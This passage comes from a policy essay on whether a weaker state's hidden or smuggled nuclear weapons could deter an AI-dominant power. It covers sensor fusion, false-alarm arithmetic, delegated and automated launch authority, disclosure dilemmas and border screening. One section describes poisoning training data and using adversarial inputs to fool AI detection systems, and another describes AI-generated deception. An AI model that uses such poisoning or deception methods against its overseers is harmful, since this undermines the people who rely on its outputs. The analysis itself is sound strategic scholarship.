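- A Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet truck-mounted missile, so it is easier to move and hide.
- The Scuds could not reach the United States, so American commanders took few risks to find them.

The fifth seems right, and an AI-dominant power could also correct the first by watching a rival for years before it attacked. The missiles that survived in Iran in 2026 are a better test of modern sensors than a hunt 35 years earlier. But size can also work in the hider's favour. Long and Green are thinking of launchers that weigh 100 tons, travel with a fuel tanker and a field kitchen, and need contact with headquarters. A single bomb in a storeroom has none of these features and is more like Iraq's biological weapons, which inspectors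 uncovered through people and paperwork.

### What AI changes for the searcher

Continuous imagery may matter more than sharper imagery. If a satellite passes over only once a day, the searcher has to identify a launcher afresh each time. Continuous coverage would let the searcher identify it once, as it leaves its garrison, and then follow it wherever it goes. People could not do this for thousands of vehicles at once, but AI might. However, a single gap in coverage breaks the track. If a launcher enters a tunnel and ten similar trucks come out, the searcher has to guess which one to follow.

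AI could also combine sources that are weak on their own. In Iraq after 2003, the Americans built an early version, the Real Time Regional Gateway, which combined intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to trace an insurgent's telephone to a particular city block. Long and Green suggest adding stealthy drones, tracking devices on vehicles, and ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that ubiquitous sensors and big-data analysis could make even moving missiles and submarines reliably detectable. That would be especially serious for countries such as Britain and France, which have kept their arsenals small because they were confident they could retaliate. The problem would not be limited to America's rivals, since other countries are also getting better at attacking mobile nuclear forces, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*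 (2020).

The greatest danger to a small hidden stockpile may come from information that nobody thought to protect. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), discusses whether AI will be able to infer secrets without a spy or a leak. Anne Neuberger, interviewed for the paper, worries that enemies will find American forces through patterns in how they operate. The inspectors who compared Iraq's imports with its hospitals' needs made this kind of inference by hand. An AI system could make millions of such comparisons across shipping records, electricity use, phone data and the careers of nuclear engineers.

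In a thought experiment in the same paper, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment. Pruet and his co-authors do not forecast this, and they say that nobody can yet measure how much AI will accelerate science. One possible route they name is better magnetic sensing. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconductors can detect very small disturbances but need extreme cold. A material that worked at higher temperatures would make such sensors much easier to use at sea. AI has shown promise in the search for one, but no breakthrough has been confirmed.

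Even after a breakthrough in the laboratory, the dominant power would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them over a large part of the ocean and keep them working to find submarines. The weaker state might notice a large deployment and change where its submarines patrol, as the Soviet Union did.

### What AI changes for the hider

Edward Geist argues that AI could act as a "fog of war machine". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, describes these machines as whole systems of deception that combine fake images and recordings, imitation signals and false radar returns. Geist also thinks there is a limit to what any searcher can know, because it always has to reason from incomplete evidence that its enemy can influence. Collecting more data may not help if the enemy supplied some of it.

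AI systems that search for hidden weapons have weaknesses. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that deliberately altered data can make a neural network confidently misidentify something, and that an enemy can corrupt a system's training data. They wrote that there was no known solution at the time. Today's systems are far more capable, but a general would still have to ask whether one that had worked well in tests would work against an enemy who had spent years preparing to fool it.

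Pimpale thinks the searcher would eventually win this contest. He accepts that a threatened state could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the side with better AI to develop countermeasures faster than the other side can adapt. This is plausible for decoys that imitate a launcher's appearance, since the dominant power could add a sensor that its rival didn't know about. It is less plausible for a weapon that gives off no signal, because better AI cannot extract information that no sensor has collected. It may, however, help the searcher decide where to put the next sensor.

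### False alarms

Suppose a weaker state has 10,000 similar vehicles, 100 of which are mobile launchers. The dominant power has an AI system that correctly identifies 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of the other vehicles. It will find 95 launchers but also flag 198 of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, so only about a third of its 293 detections will be real. Ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false detections than real ones.

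Adding sensors can solve most of this problem if their errors are independent. The table shows the results for two or three sensors as good as the original, depending on how many must agree.

| Rule for treating a vehicle as a launcher | Real launchers found | False detections | Share of detections that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor flags it | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Either of two sensors flags it | almost 100 | 392 | 20% |
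| Both of two sensors flag it | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| At least two of three sensors flag it | 99 | 12 | 89% |

A searcher with two sensors has to choose between missing launchers and chasing ordinary trucks, but a third sensor lets it nearly avoid both. This is the best argument that a searcher could find hidden launchers, and it explains why Long and Green emphasize combining sources so heavily.

A second look with the same sensor helps much less, because the same errors tend to recur. Suppose half of the 198 false detections are trucks that the sensor mistakes for launchers every time. A second look then leaves about 101 false detections and 90 real ones, so slightly less than half of the detections are real. Repeated looks also will not find a launcher that is underground.

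Good decoys also undo the advantage of three sensors. If the weaker state adds 300 decoys that register as launchers on each sensor as often as real launchers do, the two-out-of-three rule produces about 409 detections, of which 99 are real. The share of detections that are real falls from 89% to 24%. Such decoys would be hard to make, since each would have to resemble a launcher on three different kinds of sensor. A cheap decoy that fools only one sensor would hardly change the result.

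The hider's odds are much better if the weapon could be in any building. If ten bombs were hidden among a million possible places, a searcher with three independent sensors and the same error rates would still get nearly 1,200 false detections for ten real ones. Its sensors would probably do worse in practice, because a bomb indoors is much harder to detect than a launcher on a road. The searcher would first need to narrow down the million places, which an informer or a set of records could make possible in a day.

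### Destroying all of them at once

Finding 99% of the launchers isn't enough for an attacker that can't tolerate any retaliation. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the chance of locating all 100 launchers is about 48% if the sensors' errors are independent. If the attacker fires two warheads at each launcher it locates, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target (Lieber and Press's figure for silos), it will destroy 99% of the launchers it has located. The chance of destroying all 100 then falls to about 18%, and on average between one and two survive. This would take 222 warheads, or more than 800 if the attacker also had to hit the 300 good decoys.

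The launchers would also be moving. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. The attacker could cover the area with nuclear explosions, track the truck and redirect the missile in flight, or send aircraft to wait overhead. In 1988 the US Air Force estimated that improved procedures would let it retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. AI could shorten such delays, but Horowitz and his co-authors think the need for real-time information still limits what AI can contribute to a disarming strike.

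An attacker that trusted its missile defences might accept one or two surviving launchers, but it would have less reason to accept uncertainty about how many launchers existed. The examples so far assume that it knows there are 100. If it destroys 99 and believes there were only 99, it will think it is safe. American analysts missed about 100 warheads in Cuba and believed Iraq had stockpiles that did not exist. Ludvik observes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear states several times but never carried one out, though he attributes this mainly to the smaller states' conventional forces.

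On this evidence, a 5% chance of escape is reasonable for large launchers that a dominant power has watched for years, and may even be too high. It looks too low for a few bombs that never move, as long as their location stays secret. But the people who built, guard and would use those bombs know where they are, and one of them could reveal the location of the whole stockpile. This is the common-mode failure that limited the weaker state's chances in the earlier example. It gives the state a reason to tell as few people as possible, but that leaves fewer people who could use the weapons after an attack.

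## Whether the order to retaliate would be given and the threat believed

A hidden weapon deters only if someone with the authority to order retaliation would survive an attack and be willing to give the order, and the dominant power expects this before it attacks. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) cites Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as the product of capability, will, and the enemy's belief in both, and a hidden weapon provides only the capability.

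### Who gives the order when the leaders are dead

AI probably makes decapitation easier. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, counts leadership groups among the moving targets that militaries could not reliably track until recently. He thinks AI now makes reliable tracking possible by combining hacked phones, computer vision, satellites and drones.

A state can prepare for the loss of its leader by letting somebody else give the order to retaliate. North Korea's constitution, revised in March 2026, weeks after Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, allows this. Article 89, which Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* sets beside the 2023 version, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and permits him to delegate the authority to use them. Some news outlets, including Financial Express in *What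 is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response*, reported that the constitution now requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy kills Kim. But the wording Financial Express quotes, that a strike shall follow "automatically and immediately", comes from a separate law on nuclear policy, as Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes clear despite its headline. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the actual command arrangements have not changed.

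The word "automatically" in the law could mean either that a computer launches the missiles or that officers have standing orders to fire. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters that the officers would probably fire, because they see any foreign attack as a threat to their own existence.

Delegating the authority to retaliate makes retaliation more likely, but it also puts more people in a position to start a war. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow. Accounts differ, but its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

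Suppose each officer with launch authority has a 20% chance of surviving an attack and then choosing to retaliate, and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of launching when he shouldn't.

| Officers with launch authority | Chance that at least one retaliates | Chance of a wrongful launch within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |

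The first few officers add most of the deterrence, but the risk of a wrongful launch grows almost in proportion to the number of officers. Going from 10 officers to 20 makes retaliation about 10 percentage points more likely and a wrongful launch about 15 points more likely. The table also overstates the benefit of delegation, because it assumes that each officer's survival is independent of the others'. A dominant power that obtained the list of names might find them all.

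A state can reduce the everyday risk by giving its officers authority to retaliate only if they lose contact with the leadership, but a break in communications then becomes dangerous. IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* reports that critics of the North Korean policy worry about miscalculation when the leaders' communications are disrupted. A dominant power might cut those communications in a limited cyberattack, without intending to kill anyone, and set off the retaliation it was trying to avoid.

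### Orders written in advance

Britain's letters to its submarine commanders avoid the need for a surviving leader. Each new prime minister writes them by hand, and the navy destroys the previous prime minister's letters unread. A commander opens his letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government.

The commander might be wrong about that, since a faulty radio can also cut a submarine off. The letter may also be years old, and the prime minister wrote it without knowing who would attack or why. The crew must be able to fire without a code from the shore for the system to work, so only their procedures and discipline prevent an unauthorized launch.

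A sealed order also does not guarantee retaliation, because the person writing it may decide against retaliating. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told the historian Peter Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision in the 1960s if the prime minister were dead, later said that he would not have retaliated. Healey also thought that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians. His intentions did not weaken British deterrence, because Moscow did not know about them.

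### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union automated part of the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which may still exist in some form:

1. After someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
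3. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

A human therefore still made the final decision. In principle, such a system can even make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who receive a doubtful warning can switch it on and wait, confident that their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

However, Perimeter would be poorly suited to a weaker state facing an AI-dominant power. It reacted to nuclear explosions, but a dominant power might disarm its rival with conventional missiles, sabotage and cyberattacks. If the rival made the system react to those too, it would have to accept many more false alarms, because power cuts, conventional explosions and communications failures also happen for innocent reasons.

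Automating the decision to retaliate would make retaliation more certain and accidents more dangerous. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next person in his position might trust the machine, and a fully automatic system would have no one to question a false warning. Machine learning would not obviously do better than hard-coded rules, because there is almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on. An enemy might also hack the system to stop it from retaliating, and an AI-dominant power would be better at this than anyone else.

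An automatic retaliation system makes the weaker state safer only if it prevents more wars than it starts. If it cuts the chance of an attack from 2% a year to 1%, but has a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the state is no safer. It may be worse off, since a mistaken launch would provoke the dominant power's full retaliation against a country that nobody had been about to attack.

Four of the nine nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge. The United States committed in 2022 to keeping "a human in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and Britain and France followed, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Presidents Biden and Xi made a simpler joint statement in 2024. Russia has made no such pledge. The states that made these promises mostly trust their ability to launch a second strike, and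 a state that had lost that ability would have more reason to break such a promise.

### Is it rational to retaliate after losing?

Retaliation cannot reverse a defeat or bring back the destroyed missiles and dead leaders, and it invites the dominant power to strike again. The usual reason for a state to carry out a threat despite the harm to itself is to make its later threats believable, but a conquered state may be unable to make any.

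An attacker can make the survivors even less willing to retaliate by keeping casualties low. If a disarming strike killed only tens of thousands, as Pimpale thinks it could, almost everyone in the country would still be alive, and the officer guarding the last hidden bomb would put them all at risk by firing it. The attacker can foresee this and conclude that the officer won't fire.

Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to shape the theory of nuclear threats, had two replies to this problem. One was commitment. If a threat is not believable because the state making it would later prefer to back down, the state can remove that option beforehand. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to swerve or crash. Automation is an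 extreme version of this, since a computer would retaliate even when doing so was pointless, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

Schelling's other reply was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The risk that events will get out of control may be enough to deter an attacker, even if it does not believe that its victim would calmly choose to retaliate. For example, an officer who has lost his family might fire out of rage.

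This second reply works better for large forces than small ones. In the earlier example of 20 hidden weapons, an 80% chance of retaliation deterred an invasion worth 5 because the attacker's expected loss was about 10. If retaliation depends on rage or confusion and the attacker puts its chance at 10%, the expected loss falls to 1.3 and the invasion goes ahead. With 500 weapons and a 70% chance that at least one arrives, the same 10% chance of retaliation still gives an expected loss of 7, counting only the first hit. A state with a small residual force therefore needs the attacker to think retaliation is likely, which makes delegation and automation tempting despite the accidents they can cause.

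### Testing whether automation makes a threat more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument about automation with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russia's warning systems detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

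| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | each person read one version | each person read one version, with milder wording | each MP read both versions, in random order |
| Did automation raise the perceived chance of nuclear use? | yes, by 12.3 percentage points | yes | no, about 39% either way |
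| Did automation make people less willing to defy the threat? | yes | not by a statistically significant amount | yes, by about 9 percentage points |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But 42–47% still supported defying Putin, whichever threat they read. Automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points, but had no significant effect on the MPs' estimate.

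The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automation makes people back down by convincing them that Russia would really fire. The MPs became more cautious but didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. Their later article for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. It doesn't mention that the MPs showed only the second effect.

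The results also apply only partly to residual retaliation. In the scenario, a living leader who might back down makes a threat to protect a conquest. After a decapitation, there might be nobody left to order retaliation, so automation could add more credibility than it did in the experiment. But participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real weaker state would have to convince its enemy of that.

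### Conceal or reveal

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told the Americans when an American general sends his bombers. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a problem with weapons that work only while they remain secret. Such a weapon deters nobody if the state conceals it. If the state merely claims to have it, the enemy may not believe the claim, and if the state proves the claim, the enemy may learn enough to defeat the weapon. The Soviet Union later built a similar system, Perimeter, and never announced it.

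The real cases mostly concern the United States. In the 1960s it hid how well it could track Soviet submarines, for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. They did so after a spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove what had happened. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the intercepts were useful but not unique, and Soviet air defence was too large and slow to change its procedures quickly.

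Green and Long conclude from such cases, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could potentially duplicate it and doubt that the enemy can counter it. A weaker state's last hidden weapons meet neither condition, because it has few of them and may be unable to build more, and its enemy is the country best able to exploit any clue. The state therefore has reason to keep the weapons secret to protect them, but doing so removes their value as a deterrent. A weaker state might try to escape this problem in at least three ways.

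A state can reveal that its weapons exist without revealing where they are, as already happens with submarines. It is public knowledge that Britain keeps one at sea, but this does not help anyone find it. Holmes recommends the general approach of revealing what a weapon can do while concealing its technical details. But Britain can let outsiders see its submarines in port, while a state that hides bombs in unmarked buildings can only claim to have them, and a state with no bombs would make the same claim.

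Suppose the dominant power thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden bomb. It expects a rival with a bomb to always say so, and a rival without one to bluff 80% of the time. Hearing the claim should then raise its estimate only to 24%.

**Demonstrating the capability.** The rival could offer better evidence, for instance by letting a neutral country inspect the bomb. If a state with a bomb could produce such evidence 90% of the time and a bluffer could fake it 10% of the time, the dominant power's estimate that the bomb exists would rise from 20% to 69%. But the evidence may also help the dominant power find the bomb. If it cuts the bomb's chance of staying hidden from 50% to 15%, the chance that a bomb exists and survives is about 10%, compared with 12% after the bare claim, so the rival gains nothing from the demonstration.

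A nuclear test proves that a state can build a bomb, but not that any of its bombs would escape a search. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may fail when it is needed, because its crew has never practised with it under realistic conditions. But the enemy could observe such practice.

The American stealth programme shows that a demonstration can work if deception accompanies it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet system able to counter them. But the United States knew what Soviet intelligence was looking for. A weaker state would have to deceive an opponent that could check the story against far more data than the Soviet Union could.

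Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and its enemies assume that it does. The policy works largely because outsiders have gathered evidence about Israel's weapons for decades. Without such evidence, a potential attacker has only its suspicions to go on, and these can lead it to attack, as happened with Iraq in 2003. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure may also lead rivals to waste resources on countermeasures to something they only half understand. This is less useful against a dominant power with resources to spare.

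A weaker state can be more open about its command arrangements than about its weapons. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reported that North Korea put the full text of its new constitution online in November 2026, after keeping it offline for more than two years. Announcing that officers can retaliate without Kim doesn't help an enemy find a missile. But such announcements are easy to make, and an enemy with good intelligence would look for signs that the officers had practised taking over.

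### Why anonymous retaliation deters poorly

Some kinds of retaliation would be hard to trace, such as a cyberattack, sabotage or an outbreak of disease. A weaker state might find this attractive, because an enemy that doesn't know who attacked it doesn't know whom to punish. But to be deterred, the enemy has to know in advance that a particular action will bring a particular punishment. If it later suffers a disaster that looks like an accident or somebody else's crime, the damage is just as great, but the enemy doesn't learn that it was punished for attacking. It also can't stop further attacks by making concessions, since it doesn't know who wants them.

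The weaker state can solve this by announcing beforehand that it will retaliate. It then gives up most of its anonymity, since the dominant power would suspect it of any serious attack that followed a war between them. Courts and allies want evidence of who carried out an attack, but a government that has just lost a city may act on suspicion. Tracing a smuggled bomb to its owner might therefore matter less than in peacetime.

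Anonymity would still protect the individuals who carry out the attack, which might make them more willing to do it. But once a weaker state had threatened untraceable retaliation, any third country hostile to the dominant power could attack that power and expect the weaker state to be blamed. If the dominant power foresaw this, it might hesitate to start the war, because it would have to fear attacks from other countries too. This protection would be dangerous for the weaker state, because its surviving population could suffer reprisals for an attack the state neither ordered nor knew about.

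## Smuggled nuclear weapons as a way around missile defence

Missile defences cannot stop a nuclear weapon that is already inside the country they protect. In the worked example, a hidden weapon that escaped the dominant power's search still had only a 20% chance of getting through its defences. A weaker state might avoid the defences by smuggling the weapon in beforehand. American officials have worried about this since the 1940s, but there is no public evidence that any state has relied on it. The reasons for not relying on it mostly still apply, and AI would strengthen some of them.

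### What American intelligence expected

At a closed hearing of Congress in 1946, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, agreed that a few men could smuggle the parts of one into New York and destroy the city. When a senator asked how anyone could detect a bomb in a crate, he answered, "With a screwdriver." Bird and Sherwin (2001), in *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense*, write that he later persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to produce a secret study of the danger, known as the Screwdriver Report. They say American leaders played down the threat because they had no defence against it. Even so, the United States tried to develop one through a project called Doorstop, which ran from 1953 to 1970 to catch Soviet-bloc diplomats bringing in nuclear material, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2012).

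The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954) concluded that the Soviet Union could probably smuggle in and detonate a considerable number of nuclear weapons, but the analysts doubted that it would try this on a large scale. Each extra weapon would make exposure more likely, less because of American detectors than because more Soviet agents would have to take part. If the United States caught one, Moscow would lose surprise in any planned attack and might provoke the Americans into acting first. Smuggled weapons might therefore supplement Soviet bombers against a few chosen targets but could not replace the bombers.

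Later estimates reached much the same view of the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) quotes one from 1960 that called a smuggling attempt "most unlikely" unless Moscow had already decided to start a general war.

China was a harder case, and the one that most resembles a weaker state facing an AI-dominant power. In 1968, smuggling was its only way to hit the United States with nuclear weapons. The CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Weapons of Mass Destruction into the US* (1968) considered whether China might hide some there to deter an American attack, perhaps because it feared American missile defences would make its future missiles largely ineffective. The analysts thought this unlikely because China had fewer means of smuggling than the Soviet Union, it could not be sure the threat would deter anyone, and discovery might bring a devastating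 American strike.

These were American guesses about how foreign leaders would reason, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it would be too risky and out of character, when the missiles were already on their way. Stanislav Lunev, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected in 1992, later claimed that he had scouted hiding places in the United States for small nuclear weapons. Nobody has produced evidence that any weapon arrived, although a perfectly hidden one would leave none. The fear outlasted the Cold War. Zenko (2006), in *Intelligence Estimates of Nuclear Terrorism*, found that American officials had regularly worried about a clandestine nuclear attack for five decades, whether by the Soviet Union, China or al-Qaeda.

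### What screening is for

Border screening can help even if it misses most weapons, because a single interception would expose the whole plan. If screening catches one weapon in five, a state that sends five has a 67% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). A planner who doesn't know the interception rate has to allow for it being higher.

The United States created an office in 2005 to develop radiation detectors for ports and borders, at home and abroad, and to design a worldwide detection network around them. American customs officers now check nearly every arriving sea container for radiation. In 2007, Congress required the government to scan every US-bound container before it left a foreign port, but the government missed the 2012 deadline and has kept postponing it. A 2009 Government Accountability Office report, as summarized by the National Security Archive, found that a new generation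 of detectors was only a limited improvement on the old ones.

Smuggled weapons are hard to stop partly because of the volume of trade. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the number of containers passing through the world's ports doubled between 1993 and 1998 and doubled again by 2001. Spending has also favoured missile defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Smuggling Remain* (2010) noted that the Pentagon requested about $10 billion for missile defence in 2011, far more than the government spent on port security and nuclear detection combined. A dominant power that built a much better missile shield would have to correct that imbalance, since a rival that could no longer use missiles would look harder at other ways to deliver a weapon.

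The United States also has a team of weapons scientists who search for bombs inside the country. It dates from 1974, when someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless he received $200,000. According to Richelson, the team had evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents by 1996 but had deployed for only a dozen. It has therefore had little chance to show whether it could find a real bomb. In 1994 it held an exercise in New Orleans against a fictional group that had hidden nuclear devices there. The official report was positive, but the admiral responsible for the team questioned the exercise's integrity and credibility.

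### Placing a weapon in advance or moving it in a crisis

A weaker state could place weapons in the dominant power's territory years before any war, but it would then have to keep them there indefinitely. If it waited until war seemed likely, it might not have time to bring them in. CIA analysts recognised both problems in 1968.

Waiting for a crisis before smuggling weapons in is especially dangerous for a weaker state facing an AI-dominant power. A disarming attack works best as a surprise, so there may be no crisis in which to act. If there is one, the dominant power will be watching its borders more closely than usual. The weaker state might then face, within a few days, the whole 67% chance that at least one of five weapons is found, at a time when both governments already expect war.

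Acting early replaces this short period of danger with a small but permanent risk. Suppose a weaker state has five weapons abroad and the dominant power has a 5% chance of finding each one in any year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that all five stay hidden for ten years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the dominant power has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. The table compares this result with those for other numbers of weapons.

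| Weapons abroad | Chance of losing at least one within a year | Chance of losing at least one within ten years | Chance that at least one is still hidden after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 84% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

With five weapons, the state is almost certain to have at least one left after ten years, but it is also very likely to have lost at least one. If the weapons were at home, losing one would matter little as long as others survived. A bomb found in the enemy's capital is much more serious, because the government that finds it will assume there are others and may attack before anyone can use them. Within two weeks of discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States came close to invading, even though the missiles were in the territory of a Soviet ally that had agreed to take them.

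To cut the ten-year risk of discovery to 10%, the state would need to reduce each weapon's yearly chance of discovery from 5% to about 0.2%. Any government would find it hard to know that it had achieved this.

The risk that discovery of the weapons leads to war can easily outweigh the protection they give. If one discovery in four led to war, the five weapons would have about a 23% chance of causing a war within ten years, counting only the first discovery. Without them, a state that faced a 2% chance of attack each year would have an 18% chance of being attacked over the same period. Even if the smuggled weapons deterred every deliberate attack, the state would be safer without them. They would start to make sense only if the state put the chance of attack above about 2.6% a year, as a state convinced that its enemy would attack might well do.

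The state could instead keep its weapons at home and try to smuggle one out after it had lost the war. The CIA analysts of 1954 expected clandestine attacks of every kind once open war had begun. Waiting would avoid the risk of discovery in peacetime, but the weapon would have to survive the disarming attack and leave a country that the dominant power was watching closely or occupying. The dominant power would also have good reason to expect the attempt.

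Smuggled weapons are an extreme case of the conceal-or-reveal dilemma. A state that announced them to deter an attack would set off the search, and perhaps the war, that it was trying to avoid.

### Control and blame

A government has less control over a nuclear weapon hidden abroad than over the rest of its arsenal. It can't easily inspect the weapon or replace its guards, and any message to them might expose them. Delegating authority to use the weapon is also riskier abroad, because a few isolated guards might act on a false rumour. They might also defect, and the dominant power could offer them a great deal to do so.

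Handing the weapon to somebody else would make this worse. In 1968 the CIA thought the leaders of a country such as Cuba would almost certainly refuse to risk their nation's survival to further Soviet or Chinese policy. An armed group might be more willing, but it would have its own enemies and its own views on when to use a bomb.

Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a bomb given to such a group could be traced to the state that supplied it, contrary to the usual argument for using one. They examined a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators had traced 73% of those with high casualties to the group responsible, and 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Once the group was known, the supplier would be easy to identify, in their view, because few states sponsor terrorism and few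 groups have several sponsors. Only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They conclude that giving a bomb to terrorists would be as suicidal as using it directly.

Their figures come from conventional attacks by terrorist groups, and a government's intelligence service might hide its role better. But the victim may retaliate without proof. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* repeats their example of a Hezbollah nuclear attack on Israel. They find it hard to imagine that doubts about who supplied the bomb would stop Israel from retaliating against Iran.

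Nuclear forensics could supply some of the proof. Scientists compare the nuclear material in a captured bomb, or in the debris of an exploded one, with what they know about other countries' nuclear programmes, and investigators combine the results with other intelligence. They should learn more from an intact bomb than from debris, because they can also examine how it was built. How well this works in practice is uncertain. A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2001 that American forensics was too weak to support a timely response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition* quotes a 2009 US intelligence workshop's warning that "a definitive answer is not achievable" in some cases. An attacker could also try to mislead investigators. In 1970 American analysts considered whether China might plant a bomb made to look Soviet to start a crisis or war between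 its two enemies.

In residual retaliation, forensics matters most before the war. If investigators trace a smuggled bomb to its owner at that stage, the dominant power has a reason to attack that it can show to its allies.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 showed how much a state can smuggle into a large, heavily policed country. Its security service had secretly brought the drones into Russia and trucked them to positions near several bases. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, and the attack hit bases as far away as eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Many of the aircraft hit were bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, so cheap drones launched from inside Russia had damaged part of its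 nuclear deterrent.

Ukraine planned the operation for more than 18 months, and Russia's security services failed to uncover it even though the two countries were at war. This is strong evidence that even a police state at war does not automatically know what is moving along its roads. But Russia in 2025 was not an AI-dominant power, and several of Ukraine's advantages would disappear if the cargo were nuclear.

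If Russia had stopped one of the trucks, Ukraine would have lost some drones and perhaps the rest of the operation, but the war would have gone on much as before. Ukraine also had to keep the secret only until the attack, while a deterrent has to stay hidden for as long as the danger lasts. If each of five weapons had a 5% yearly risk of discovery, the chance of losing at least one within 18 months would be 32%. Drones are also ordinary commercial goods, whereas nuclear material is radioactive, scarce and closely watched by foreign intelligence agencies from the moment a state produces it.

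Above all, Spiderweb was an attack and not a deterrent, so Ukraine never had to reveal it in advance.

### What AI would change

The dominant power could tolerate more false alarms when searching for smuggled weapons at its borders than when hunting for mobile missiles abroad. A false alarm about a missile launcher can waste a warhead, whereas one about a container leads only to an unnecessary inspection. An AI system far too inaccurate to guide a nuclear strike could therefore still be very useful to customs officers. If it reviewed the records of 10 million containers a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 10,000 harmless containers to open, or fewer than 30 a day across the whole country.

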